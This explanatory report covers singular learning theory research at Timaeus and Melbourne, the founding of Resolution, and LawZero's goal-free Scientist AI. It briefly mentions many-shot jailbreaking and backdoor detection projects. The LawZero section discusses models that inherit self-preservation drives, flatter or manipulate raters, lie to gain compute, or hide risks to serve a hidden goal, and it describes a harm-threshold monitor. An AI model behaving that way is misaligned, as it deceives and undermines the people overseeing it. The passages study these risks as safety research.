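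For 2025, Timaeus advertised for one research lead, two research scientists and one research engineer, at $70,000 to $140,000 a year. The lead would design new lines of research and mentor the others. The engineer would turn the researchers' theoretical ideas into tools and scale experiments to models with around 100 billion parameters. Applicants did not need to know SLT in depth, so the existing team would have to teach the new hires.

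## Whether theory and experiment corrected each other in the Melbourne work

Melbourne and Timaeus published theory and experiments together, but joint papers alone don't show that either the theory or the experiments influenced the other. Better evidence comes from the times when the collaborators had to revise a claim, defend an assumption or act on a prediction.

### S-shaped curves and phase transitions

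*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, July 2023) set out the agenda for developmental interpretability, which was founded on the idea that networks acquire their internal structure in phase transitions. If the idea is right, researchers who can detect these transitions know when to look for new abilities, including dangerous ones. Sudden changes also matter for safety because forecasts based on a model's earlier behaviour are most likely to fail when they occur. When Timaeus launched that October, it admitted that nobody knew how common phase transitions were.

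A reader of the launch post raised a more basic objection. Researchers often use "phase transition" for any S-shaped loss curve, one that falls slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. In physics, a phase transition involves a change in which state minimizes some form of energy, and an S-shaped curve can arise without one. Suppose a model solves a task by multiplying the outputs of two parts, and both outputs start near zero. The loss falls slowly at first because improving either part hardly helps while the other's output is tiny. As both outputs grow, each part makes the other more useful and the loss falls quickly, until little error is left. An induction head needs information from a previous-token head, so the same effect could explain why induction heads seem to appear suddenly.

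In his reply, Murfet distinguished two kinds of transition. In a dynamical transition, training moves from near one critical point to near another. In a Bayesian transition, which corresponds to a phase transition in physics, the idealized learner changes its preferred solution as it receives more data, as in the switch from pentagon to hexagon. Murfet connected the two with the free energy formula. If training moves to a solution with a lower loss and a higher learning coefficient λ, the idealized learner should make the same switch at some number of data points, n. Researchers can therefore look for evidence of a Bayesian transition by estimating the LLC before and after the move in training. Chen and colleagues point out that this evidence is more reliable if the switch happens at a large n.

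The reply was good because it replaced an argument about words with something to measure. It did not rule out the reader's explanation, since the same event could be both an S-curve with two interacting parts and a Bayesian transition. Murfet also accepted that nobody had established Bayesian transitions in networks larger than toy models, although he was reasonably confident that they existed.

After the transformer experiments, the collaborators changed their vocabulary. In February 2024 Timaeus reported that the transitions were "not necessarily fast when measured in SGD steps" (steps of stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary way to train a network), so it borrowed the term "developmental stages" from biology. One stage of the regression transformer had lasted 280,000 steps. In the language model, what had looked like a single bump in the loss curve contained two separate stages.

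Timaeus still considered the stages consistent with Bayesian phase transitions. This is plausible for stages where the LLC rose, but in the regression model's longest stage the LLC fell while the model kept improving on typical sequences. At any number of data points, the free energy formula should favor a solution that is both more accurate and simpler, so it predicts no switch for that stage.

Timaeus now expected that enough important structure would form in stages, without predicting that all structure would. Experiments had led the group to give up the idea that these changes must be fast, which is a clear case of measurement correcting theory. The revised claim is harder to test because it doesn't specify how much structure is enough.

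### Whether a Bayesian theory can describe ordinary training

SLT's theorems are about an idealized Bayesian learner, whereas engineers train networks with SGD. Critics often raise this gap, but in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse set it aside because he thought the two processes were similar enough in practice. His main complaint was that SLT does not explain why neural networks generalize to unseen data.

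A network with 500,000 parameters can learn from 50,000 images of digits and then recognize new images, even though it could have fitted the original images in many ways that would fail on new ones. The explanation SLT seems to offer is that the idealized learner favours solutions with a low λ, and that these solutions are simple. Skalse objected that the link between low λ and simplicity is an assumption.

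Skalse gave the example of a model with 15 parameters that represents polynomials up to x⁴. One parameter sets the constant term, the product of two others sets the coefficient of x, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. If the only data point is (1, 1), the constant function 1 and the function x⁴ both fit. The constant is the more sensible guess, but Skalse argued that x⁴ has the lower λ because there are more ways to change the parameters around it without changing the function.

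The example doesn't quite work. With one data point, the loss depends only on the polynomial's value at x = 1, and the constant term can change that value by itself, so λ is 1/2 at every solution. Murfet was also unsure which solution had the lower coefficient, but he agreed that somebody could build a model with the property Skalse had in mind. The one-parameter model described earlier has that property, because a random lookup table has a lower λ in it than a plain copy. Skalse's general point therefore stands. Whether a low λ means a sensible solution depends on which functions the parameters produce and on the prior probability of each setting, and SLT's general theorems establish little about either.

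Murfet replied that there were two puzzles. One is how a model with so many parameters can generalize at all, when the Bayesian information criterion would reject it. He thought SLT came close to solving this, apart from open questions that included the gap between Bayesian learning and SGD. The other is why neural networks in particular generalize on the kinds of data people care about, and here he considered SLT's results "far from resolving" the question. SLT does narrow it down. The idealized learner's error on new data is roughly

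L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the loss of the solution and ν is a second quantity from SLT, the singular fluctuation. The puzzle is then why all three quantities are low for neural networks on natural data. Skalse accepted that this was a real step, but expected to learn more by studying how parameters map to functions.

Liam Carroll, who had written an introduction to SLT that Skalse criticized, thought the polynomial example was unrepresentative and that λ tracks simplicity reasonably well in practice. Skalse agreed that this was probably true of neural networks, but said the mathematics of SLT did not show it. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, suggested a table comparing what people want to know with SLT's current results.

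Skalse's other main objection was that SLT's theorems describe the limit of infinite data, where older theories already explain generalization. Murfet answered that whether such a limit is useful in practice is "an empirical question, not something that is settled at the blackboard". He cited the toy model, where the free energy formula had worked with relatively little data, but did not claim that it would work for language models.

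The exchange corrected what SLT's supporters said about the theory, but not the theory itself. Murfet conceded that some people had come to believe SLT explained more than it did, and that Skalse had fairly criticized how its supporters presented it. He said its value for now was in understanding phase transitions and emerging structure.

Murfet thought he was probably more worried than Skalse about the gap between Bayesian learning and SGD. Dmitry Vaintrob, who had studied networks that learn modular addition, also thought many people underestimated the gap. He argued that explaining why such networks sometimes memorize instead of generalizing requires treating the two processes as very different.

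Later work has narrowed the gap. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) notes that there is little reason in advance to expect SGD to prefer more singular solutions. But it shows that SGLD, the noisy method used to estimate the LLC, drifts towards such solutions when its steps are small, and that the pull becomes extremely strong close to them. SLT's supporters would hope for a drift in this direction. However, SGLD adds artificial noise, so the result does not automatically apply to ordinary training.

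*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) compares real training with a Bayesian theory of how attention heads that copy earlier text emerge. The theory's predictions matched networks trained with Adam, a common variant of SGD, after the researchers discarded runs that got stuck in poor solutions. Real networks can get stuck, but the theory's idealized learner cannot, because it eventually explores every region. The theory therefore describes successful training well but cannot predict which runs will fail.

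*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which Murfet co-wrote, describes SLT's account of learning as verified for Bayesian learning in small models but only "conjecturally related" to the stages of ordinary training.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by treating the area around each saved copy of a network as a small Bayesian model, as *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) does. The LLC then describes the network's current state, whatever process produced it. But this does not justify predictions about where training will go next, and on that question the experiments have gone further than the mathematics.

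### How far to trust the sampler

The LLC estimator also relies on SGLD, which still lacks a proof that it works for singular models. The usual proofs for such samplers assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance. In *From Global to Local*, first released in July 2025, Rohan Hitchcock, then a Melbourne doctoral student, and Jesse Hoogland showed that deep linear networks break this assumption. With N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N in the parameters, so with two layers the gradient can grow as the cube of the distance. Far enough from the minimum, a step towards it overshoots and lands even further away on the other side, and the next step is larger still.

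Estimates of the LLC seem to work anyway, perhaps because the sampler stays close to where it started. Hitchcock and Hoogland designed a benchmark, again using deep linear networks, to test how well the estimates work.

Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark used a theorem to fix a weakness in the earlier tests on linear networks. Those tests compared each estimate with Aoyagi's formula, which gives the lowest LLC of any perfect solution to a task, but the true value at a randomly generated solution can be higher. Simon Pepin Lehalleur, who had worked out the geometry of these solutions with Richárd Rimányi, explained it to Hitchcock and Hoogland and commented on an early version of their work. They then separately tested the most degenerate solutions, where Aoyagi's formula is exact, and arbitrary solutions, whose LLC they could calculate from Lehalleur and Rimányi's results.

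Hitchcock and Hoogland tested the most degenerate solutions in networks of about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Calculating the LLC of an arbitrary solution is much harder, so they tested arbitrary solutions only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters. Each run used a million data points and took 50,000 steps, of which they discarded the first 90%. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, provided the computing power and also supported Hitchcock's doctorate.

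They compared five samplers: plain SGLD, two versions that adapt the step size for each parameter (based on RMSProp and Adam), and two that use momentum. On the larger networks, the RMSProp and Adam versions did best. They gave accurate estimates over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between networks. Plain SGLD was also accurate on average at some step sizes, but a significant share of its runs at those step sizes diverged. The advantage of the adaptive samplers was smaller at 100 million parameters than at 10 million, and less clear at 100,000.

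Hitchcock and Hoogland recommended RMSProp because its failures are obvious. If the step size is too large, the estimate becomes absurdly high or the program returns no number. Timaeus's engineers had adopted a method based on RMSProp for large models by February 2025, so the benchmark supported a choice they had made in practice.

The small networks also revealed biases that depended on the kind of solution:

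| Sampler | Most degenerate solutions | Arbitrary solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGLD | Estimates too low | Accurate |
| RMSProp and Adam versions | About right or slightly high | Consistently too high |
| Momentum samplers | Fairly accurate | Fairly accurate and more precise |

Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain why the adaptive samplers overestimated. The biases make absolute values unreliable but affect rankings less. The most degenerate solutions have the lowest LLC, so underestimating them or overestimating the others exaggerates the difference between two solutions of the same network without reversing their order. The adaptive samplers also ranked solutions correctly at smaller step sizes than they needed to estimate values accurately. When a network's LLC rises during training, the direction of the change is therefore more trustworthy than its size, though comparisons between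 different networks are riskier.

To go beyond linear networks, Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried the samplers on individual attention heads in a four-layer language model. The RMSProp version gave consistent LLC curves over training and plain SGLD did not, but there were no known correct LLC values to compare them with.

Theory improved the benchmark, and engineers got useful advice from the benchmark, but no theorem yet explains why local sampling works. The Melbourne researchers describe this as an open theoretical problem. Even the theorem behind the estimator does not strictly cover their experiments, because it assumes that the parameters stay within a bounded region, whereas the program only pulls them back towards the starting point.

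### From measuring a model to choosing its data

Work on susceptibilities began as theory, became a way to measure networks, and then led to predictions about how to change them. A susceptibility measures how some property of a model responds to a slight change in its data. The term comes from physics, where it can describe how much a material's magnetization changes in a magnetic field. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, defined it for neural networks as

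χ = (1/nβ) × (rate of change of ⟨φ⟩ as h rises from zero).

Here h is the share of new data in the mix, φ is the property of interest, and ⟨φ⟩ is its average over the settings the sampler visits. For an attention head, φ is the excess loss when only that head's weights vary. The LLC estimator for single heads uses the same average, so the susceptibility is roughly the rate at which a head's LLC changes as the data change.

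Measuring this directly would mean sampling again for every change in the data. Baker and colleagues proved that it also equals

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL),

where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old data. The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. This formula needs samples only from around the original model.

The two formulas agree in a one-parameter example. Suppose the loss is w² on the old data and 2w² on the new data, φ is w², and nβ is 10. When the new data's share is h, the average of φ is 0.05/(1 + h). Its rate of change at h = 0 is −0.05, and dividing by 10 gives χ = −0.005. In the original samples, φ and ΔL are both w² and their covariance is 0.005, so the second formula also gives −0.005.

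Baker and colleagues calculated a susceptibility for each of the 16 attention heads in the 3-million-parameter language model, one token at a time. After they subtracted each head's average, a negative value suggested the head helped predict the token, and a positive value suggested the head suppressed it. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a table of numbers.

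The main pattern accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second, and broadly separated the starts of words from their ends. The next pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the five heads of the induction circuit (the two induction heads and the three first-layer heads that supply them with information) from the other 11. The researchers already knew which heads to look for, but the same separation appeared in all four training runs they examined, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence. They named the quality of the sampling as the method's main limitation.

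*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. The resulting 780,000 sets of susceptibilities formed interpretable clusters, such as sentence openings, mathematical notation and code-like syntax.

If susceptibilities predict how a model responds to data, researchers should be able to work backwards from a desired response to the data that would produce it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, did this by arranging the susceptibilities in a table, χ, with a row for each part of the model and a column for each piece of data. For small changes,

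change in model = χ × change in data.

They then used a standard generalization of the matrix inverse to find the smallest change in the data that would produce the desired change in the model, or come as close as possible.

Their first test was on the induction circuit. Using the pattern that Baker and colleagues had found, they gave the tokens most associated with the circuit a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 during training, and trained four models with each weight. With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed, and higher weights made them form earlier and more strongly. Models with the normal weight of 1 usually had one induction head and sometimes two, whereas those with a weight of 4 often had three. Removing the text that a circuit helps predict would probably suppress the circuit under almost any theory, so the results are better evidence that susceptibilities identified the right text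 than that SLT is correct. The intervention also somewhat affected how the models responded to other patterns, such as numbers and parts of words.

In the second, more demanding test, Wang and Murfet trained transformers to decide whether sequences of brackets were properly nested. They excluded from the training data every badly nested sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "))((". A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets. Testing it on the excluded sequences shows which rule it learned, because only a model that counts accepts them.

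Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so according to SLT the idealized learner should prefer the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find examples that should raise the LLC of one rule more than the other's. They added similar examples to the training data and trained 100 models on each version:

| Training data | Expected effect on the LLC | Measured effect on the LLC | Average accuracy on the omitted sequences |
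|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | Rises for nesting | Rises for nesting, little change for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | Rises for counting | Falls for both, but more for nesting | 0.497 |

An accuracy near 1 means the models check nesting, and one near 0 means they count. The "almost nested" examples worked as the theory predicted, and all 100 models learned to count. The "almost equal" examples moved the models towards nesting, as intended. Wang and Murfet had expected this to happen because the examples would make counting more complex, but the examples made nesting simpler instead.

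This is some of the best evidence that a Bayesian calculation can help predict what ordinary training will do, but it is limited. Wang and Murfet call the connection with SGD a hypothesis. They compared their modified data only with the original data, not with examples chosen by a method that needs less computation. Their models were small, and they did not test whether the technique can control behaviour that matters for safety.

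Patterning integrates theory and experiment more closely than the work on the sampler did. Wang and Murfet used SLT to choose examples that few people would otherwise have picked, and to make separate predictions about how the LLC would change and which rule the models would learn. One of the LLC predictions failed. The theory's equations describe infinitely small changes to the data, and Wang and Murfet suspect that their changes were too large for that approximation. They have yet to work out when it breaks down, so the experiment has given theorists a well-defined problem but has not yet changed the theory. Wang and Murfet wrote the paper by themselves, so the roles of theorist and engineer had also become hard to separate.

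## From Melbourne to one organization: Timaeus joins Resolution

In early 2025 the mathematician Daniel Murfet gave up his tenured post at the University of Melbourne to direct research at Timaeus, which had been testing his ideas. He gives the date in *Daniel Murfet*, his profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. A year earlier, Timaeus had said its bottleneck was a shortage of senior researchers.

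The move largely ended the paired arrangement, because the person who set the theoretical agenda and the people who ran the experiments now had the same employer. Wang and Murfet both listed Timaeus as their only affiliation when they published their work on patterning in January 2026. The merger five months later was meant to bring Timaeus together with researchers from other branches of alignment.

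### Where the Melbourne group went

Susan Wei had already moved to Monash University, so Melbourne had lost both senior mathematicians behind the estimator. Their students and junior collaborators had scattered too, but most were still working on singular learning theory (SLT).

Edmund Lau, who led the work on the estimator as a student, was a researcher at UK AISI by November 2025. He had a leading role in its call for research on learning theory, according to Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*. In that call, AISI, a government funder, suggests the local learning coefficient (LLC) as one way to tell different phases of training apart. It cites the two main papers from 2023 by the Melbourne group, the small mathematics group that made the measure usable that year.

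Liam Carroll wrote a master's thesis on phase transitions in 2021, with Murfet as his supervisor. He later joined the Gradient Institute, an Australian nonprofit, to build tools that use SLT to check the safety of AI systems. Timaeus helps fund his position, according to Gradient Institute's *Liam Carroll*.

Matthew Farrugia-Roberts earned two degrees at Melbourne and started a doctorate at Oxford in 2024, according to the University of Oxford's *Matthew Farrugia-Roberts*. He is also leading the development of introductory teaching material on SLT with Iliad, an organization for mathematical alignment research.

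Zach Furman moved in the opposite direction, to a university, after working in the aerospace industry and then with Timaeus. Future of Life Institute's *Zachary Furman* lists his organization as the University of Melbourne. Gerraty, a doctoral student at Melbourne, also works on SLT, using techniques from quantum field theory to study singularities in the loss of neural networks and infer what the networks compute.

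Murfet also kept up his links with Australian mathematicians. In November and December 2025 he, Wei and Geordie Williamson ran a six-week programme in Sydney for mathematicians who wanted to work on AI safety but didn't know where to start. Several talks were about gaps in the theory behind Timaeus's measurements. Rohan Hitchcock spoke about how long a sampler takes to leave the region around its starting point, which helps determine what an LLC estimate measures. Simon Pepin Lehalleur discussed the smaller terms in Watanabe's formulas, which researchers may need to understand before they can give susceptibilities a rigorous theoretical basis.

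Some of this work has public support that doesn't depend on Timaeus. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* has an author who had an Australian government scholarship, and money and computing power from the national science agency, CSIRO. Australian universities therefore still have students, theory and some compute, but they have fewer senior people who know the subject well enough to supervise it.

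### Four projects proposed in 2024

In 2024 Timaeus asked donors on Manifund for $670,000 to carry out four safety projects. It received $80,680, or 12%. At the roughly $208,000 per person that Timaeus had available in 2025, this would have paid for one person for less than five months. Timaeus' *Final update and close-out* (2026), published in August, explains what became of each project:

| Project | Subject | Outcome |
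|---|---|---|
| Understanding-based evaluations | Testing models with the help of knowledge about how they work | Unpublished, though some ideas went into a later paper |
| Backdoor detection | Using the LLC to find hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers | Timaeus built no detector |
| Simplicity and deception | Whether a preference for simple solutions could make training produce deceptive models | A position paper, followed by the work on patterning |
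| Many-shot jailbreaking | How a long prompt full of examples can overcome a model's safety training | Not done |

Timaeus said it didn't try to finish all four because it didn't receive all the money and its priorities changed as the research went on. It didn't say how much each reason mattered, but lack of money doesn't explain why the evaluations work went unpublished. Timaeus did some of that work, then decided it was worth less because other researchers had independently taken up key ideas. One of these was item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together.

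A lack of money more plausibly explains what happened to the second and fourth projects. But Timaeus had about $2.5 million for 2025, almost four times what it had wanted for all four projects, and its other funders included UK AISI and Coefficient Giving. Unless those grants were tied to other work, Timaeus could have afforded a backdoor detector and chose to do something else. By then, the shortfall on Manifund probably mattered less than the change in priorities.

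Some of the abandoned ideas still turned out well. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which pursued part of the evaluations project with UK AISI funding, proves a result from Lau's doctoral thesis. One way to send a dataset in few bits is to send a model of the data first, then the data compressed using that model. The more precisely the model's parameters must be specified, the longer the message. The paper proves that there is a code of this kind whose extra length, for large datasets, depends on the LLC. The LLC therefore has a meaning outside Bayesian statistics, as part of the length of a model's description.

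Someone outside Timaeus also detected backdoors, using the Bayesian influence function, a method that estimates how training data affect a model. It is closely related to the measure Timaeus had planned to use, and ML Anthology's page *Furman, Zach* lists Furman and Hoogland among the method's five authors. Because they had published the method, others could do the safety project.

The third project led to the most research. Timaeus says patterning is aimed at biases in reward models, which score an AI system's answers during training. However, the experiments in the January 2026 paper were on induction heads and brackets, so the safety application was still some way off. For the fourth project, the nearest substitute is *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026), which is about drawing particular behaviour out of a model. It warns that such methods can support safety testing but could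 also help people search for harmful prompts.

The collaborators made more obvious progress in measuring large models. By 2026 researchers had applied the LLC and related measures to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, more than 2,000 times the size of the first one that Timaeus and Melbourne studied, and to a reward model with 9 billion. But *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes three gaps in this work. Nobody had checked the estimates against a mechanism that other methods had independently found in a model of that size. Researchers had no standard for how far the sampler should move the parameters, which is close to the problem Hitchcock discussed in Sydney. They also hadn't shown that the LLC revealed more than Fisher information, an older measure of how sensitive a model's predictions are to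 its parameters.

### The founding of Resolution

In June 2026 Timaeus joined researchers from UK AISI's alignment team to found a nonprofit called Sequent. Two weeks later they renamed it Resolution, because a friend had launched a company called Sequent about a month before they did. The new name refers partly to resolution of singularities, a technique from algebraic geometry that rewrites a singular shape in a smoother form.

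Four of the seven founders came from Timaeus: Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi. The other three came from UK AISI, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had earlier worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving the institute to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. Resolution's main office is there, in Berkeley, and some of its researchers work remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

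The two groups knew each other well. UK AISI had funded Timaeus, and Lau had moved from Melbourne to the institute. AISI's alignment team had also run the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, and chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications in the first round. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the team had bet on building up the field while at the institute, whereas Resolution would bet more on automation.

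Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) promised Resolution $160 million. Of this, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the organization needs. Resolution says the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now.

Even the base grant is about 43 times what Timaeus had for 2025, though it may have to last for several years. Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Its advert on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board offers research engineers who work in person $236,000 to $930,000, depending on level, compared with the $70,000 to $140,000 Timaeus offered for its posts in 2025.

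### The case for one organization

Resolution's founders believe that AI far more capable than people may arrive within a few years, and much of their argument depends on this. If separate organizations share ideas every six months, they will have few chances to build on each other's work before then. Irving thinks the most likely timescale is two to three years, which would allow four to six exchanges.

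The founders give their own fields as an example. SLT might show when to intervene in training and which features of a model can be changed, but not how the model should behave. Scalable oversight, which some of the founders from UK AISI work on, could supply that goal. It uses AI systems to help people supervise work they can't easily check themselves. In one version, called debate, two models argue opposite sides in front of a judge. Learning theory might in turn show whether ordinary training ever reaches the honest strategies that make debate safe in theory.

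This combination would be valuable, but it depends on closing the gap between SLT's idealized learner and ordinary training. Sharing a building may help the researchers work on that gap, but it doesn't reconcile the two theories. The six-month interval is also an illustration, and the founders worked out this example while still in separate organizations. Murfet's early work with Timaeus shows that one well-placed person can carry ideas between two institutions much faster.

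The argument about engineering is stronger. Resolution says that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet influenced how companies build their most advanced models. It thinks theorists need automated research to have that influence within two or three years, and that this takes engineering on a scale that small organizations struggle to afford. Research teams in one organization can share tools that separate nonprofits would each have to build.

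Security has a similar fixed cost. AI companies now keep some of their strongest models private for long periods, and they may refuse to share them with an organization that could leak them. One large nonprofit can spread the cost of good security over many projects. It might still be unable to get access, since a company may need someone else's permission to share a model. The founders also expect a large organization to raise money more easily, and the six-week grant is evidence for this.

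Resolution's plans for automation are the most speculative part of the case. Irving argues that theory should be easier to automate than experiments because a computer can check a proof. The founders also point to AI's recent disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Researchers could then check theory and experiments against each other, which would help them discard false progress sooner.

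But much of the difficulty in theory lies in choosing definitions, before there is anything to prove. The local learning coefficient (LLC) was useful because somebody chose to define a quantity that researchers could estimate in a real network. Resolution's founders accept that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI systems lack the judgement of the best human researchers. They aren't confident that automation will work in time. They plan to have experienced people direct the AI systems, so the shortage of senior researchers that limited Timaeus could limit Resolution too.

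Joining an AI company would have solved some of these problems, including access to models. The founders stayed independent partly because they "might need to yell" if they find that alignment is too hard. Clark makes the same point in favour of the new organization in *Import AI 461*, although he co-founded Anthropic.

Resolution gives each research director a good deal of control over research, hiring and culture, under Irving's overall leadership, to keep some of the advantages of small teams. Its agent foundations team, which studies the theory of minds and rational agents, shows how much the teams can disagree. Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, writes that most safety research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that delaying it is generally a higher priority. He doesn't want his team's decision to join to count as an endorsement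 of everything else at Resolution. This independence should protect unusual ideas, but it also means that teams can have little influence on each other's work despite sharing an employer.

### The cost to other groups

Resolution's founders acknowledge in the launch post that it may take experienced researchers from other organizations at a time when funders already struggle to find enough of them to lead new groups. Resolution also has no current plan to recruit or develop people who need a lot of mentoring, which the founders acknowledge could reduce opportunities for early-career researchers.

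Irving's departure has already hurt UK AISI somewhat. Before he left, he was asking for someone to take over his job, and he told 80,000 Hours that the institute finds it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior ones. He is staying on as an adviser.

The second drawback matters because junior people, including students such as Lau and Chen, did much of the work that made Timaeus worth merging with. Farrugia-Roberts got involved through a six-week grant for a literature review, which he never finished. He used part of the time to reproduce an earlier experiment on in-context learning, which became the basis of the joint paper on developmental stages. He also learned to use Google's free chips and taught other researchers to do the same. An organization that hires only established researchers would probably have missed him.

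Resolution intends to soften both effects. Part of its grant is for supporting outside research, it plans to publish openly by default, and it hopes to share its automation tools with other nonprofits. Gillen says the agent foundations team will eventually hire interns and junior researchers, so the policy is not absolute. But new researchers still have to learn SLT, and universities that can't match Resolution's salaries will probably do most of the teaching.

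### Failed or outgrown

The merger is poor evidence that Melbourne and Timaeus were wrong to work as separate organizations. Murfet had already been at Timaeus for more than a year, the case for Resolution is mostly about combining several theories and automating the research, and the founders don't criticize the earlier arrangement.

Murfet's departure from Melbourne reveals more about the weaknesses of the early partnership, which relied heavily on one busy professor. A second senior theorist might have shared the work, but few people knew both the mathematics and the machine learning.

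The main evidence that the partnership succeeded is its research. Within two and a half years of the launch of Timaeus, the collaborators had gone from studying a toy model with 18 parameters to predicting how changes in training data would affect what a model learned, and some of those predictions were right. The size of the grant is weaker evidence, since Coefficient Giving was also backing Irving, the researchers from UK AISI and a plan for automation that had little to do with Melbourne.

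By the founders' own standard, though, Timaeus had not reached its larger goal, because theory had not yet changed how AI companies built their most advanced models. That was a lot to expect from a group with eight staff in early 2025. "Outgrown" is the fairer description of the partnership, but it lasted less than two years in its original form and ended when its central figure left the university. It therefore offers little evidence that a theory group and a nonprofit can divide the work this way for long.

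## Professors who direct the nonprofit themselves: LawZero and Transluce

Murfet left his university to direct research at Timaeus, but Yoshua Bengio and Jacob Steinhardt each founded a nonprofit while keeping a university post. Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal who helped develop modern neural networks, is co-president and scientific director of LawZero. Steinhardt is an assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and chief executive of Transluce, according to MATS's *Jacob Steinhardt*. Both can set a university group's agenda and decide what a nonprofit's engineers build.

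### LawZero's staff and money

LawZero grew out of Mila, a Quebec AI institute that Bengio also founded. When it opened in June 2025, LawZero (2025) reported a technical team of more than 15 researchers. Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that by July 2026 it had roughly 40 staff on the second floor of Mila's building and hoped to have 100 within a year. In February 2026, Hemmadi (2026) had reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* that Canada's AI minister had spoken of more than 200 staff.

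There appears to be no public count of LawZero's theorists and engineers, but the author list of its main theory paper, from July 2026, gives some indication of who does the theory. Ten of the 16 authors work at LawZero, and four of those ten also list Mila or a university. Four others are at Arb Research, a consultancy, and the last two are at Berkeley and Oxford. LawZero therefore employs theorists, unlike BERI, which left the theory to the professors it helped.

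Bengio told 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropists. In September, Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). LawZero plans to open a Berlin office and set up computing infrastructure with two Canadian data-centre companies, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). At its launch, LawZero said that being a nonprofit would insulate it from market and government pressures. If the two governments pay anything close to the full amount, they will be by far its largest funders.

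### A predictor without goals

LawZero is trying to build Scientist AI, a system without goals of its own that would estimate the probability that statements are true. Bengio and twelve colleagues proposed the design in 2025, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory in detail.

Companies usually train a language model to imitate human text, then reward it for answers that people like. Bengio and colleagues argue that both steps can give a model goals that nobody chose. Imitation can pass on human drives such as self-preservation, and rewards can favour answers that flatter or manipulate the people who rate them.

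Scientist AI would still learn mostly from human text, but software would first label most of it as a record of what somebody said. Bengio and colleagues call this step contextualization. Suppose the predictor gives a drug a 10% chance of working, and then the company that makes it says it works. A model that imitates text might just repeat the claim. But if companies make such claims for 95% of the drugs that work and 60% of those that don't, the probability should rise only to 0.095 ÷ (0.095 + 0.54), or about 15%.

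During training, a component called the Explainer suggests reasons why the company made its claim, and these must include the possibility that the drug works. The predictor then has to assign that statement a probability, even if nobody has labelled it true or false. Mathematical proofs and the outputs of computer programs provide examples of plain factual statements. Users could later ask about a fact in the same plain form, instead of asking what a person would say about it.

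The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that nothing in it depends on what happens after the system gives an answer. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a system rewarded for accurate predictions in the future could gain by lying to get more compute, or by making the world simpler to predict. Scientist AI would instead learn only to explain a fixed set of past data. LawZero could not even choose between saved copies of the predictor by checking how their forecasts turned out in use.

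The same predictor could also screen its own answers, or the actions of other AI systems. A separate program would use it to estimate how likely a particular harm is with and without the action. For example, if the chance of harm is 2% with the action and 0.1% without it, the action raises the odds of harm about 20 times. If the threshold is a tenfold increase, the program blocks the action. Bengio thinks society should choose the threshold.

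### Why a dangerous predictor should be rare

A predictor could still turn out dangerous by accident, for instance by developing a hidden goal and hiding the risks of actions that serve it. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

To define R, they group all possible predictors by fit to the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

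The bound is simple algebra, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a predictor would usually have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions to cause serious harm, and a random predictor would almost never do that. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world.

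The assumption about C seems less secure. Training could favour a skill because it improves predictions, and that skill could also make coordinated deception easier. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such an accidental link is possible, but their argument depends on it being weak. Neither number is known for a working system.

The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or AI agents built on top of the predictor. It measures danger by what an ideal learner would conclude from the training data, so it offers no protection against a hazard that the data don't reveal.

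### From requirements to experiments

LawZero does not appear to have published results from any version of Scientist AI. The July 2026 paper lists what contextualization must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *Research* page includes no prototype results, though it doesn't list all of LawZero's papers. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

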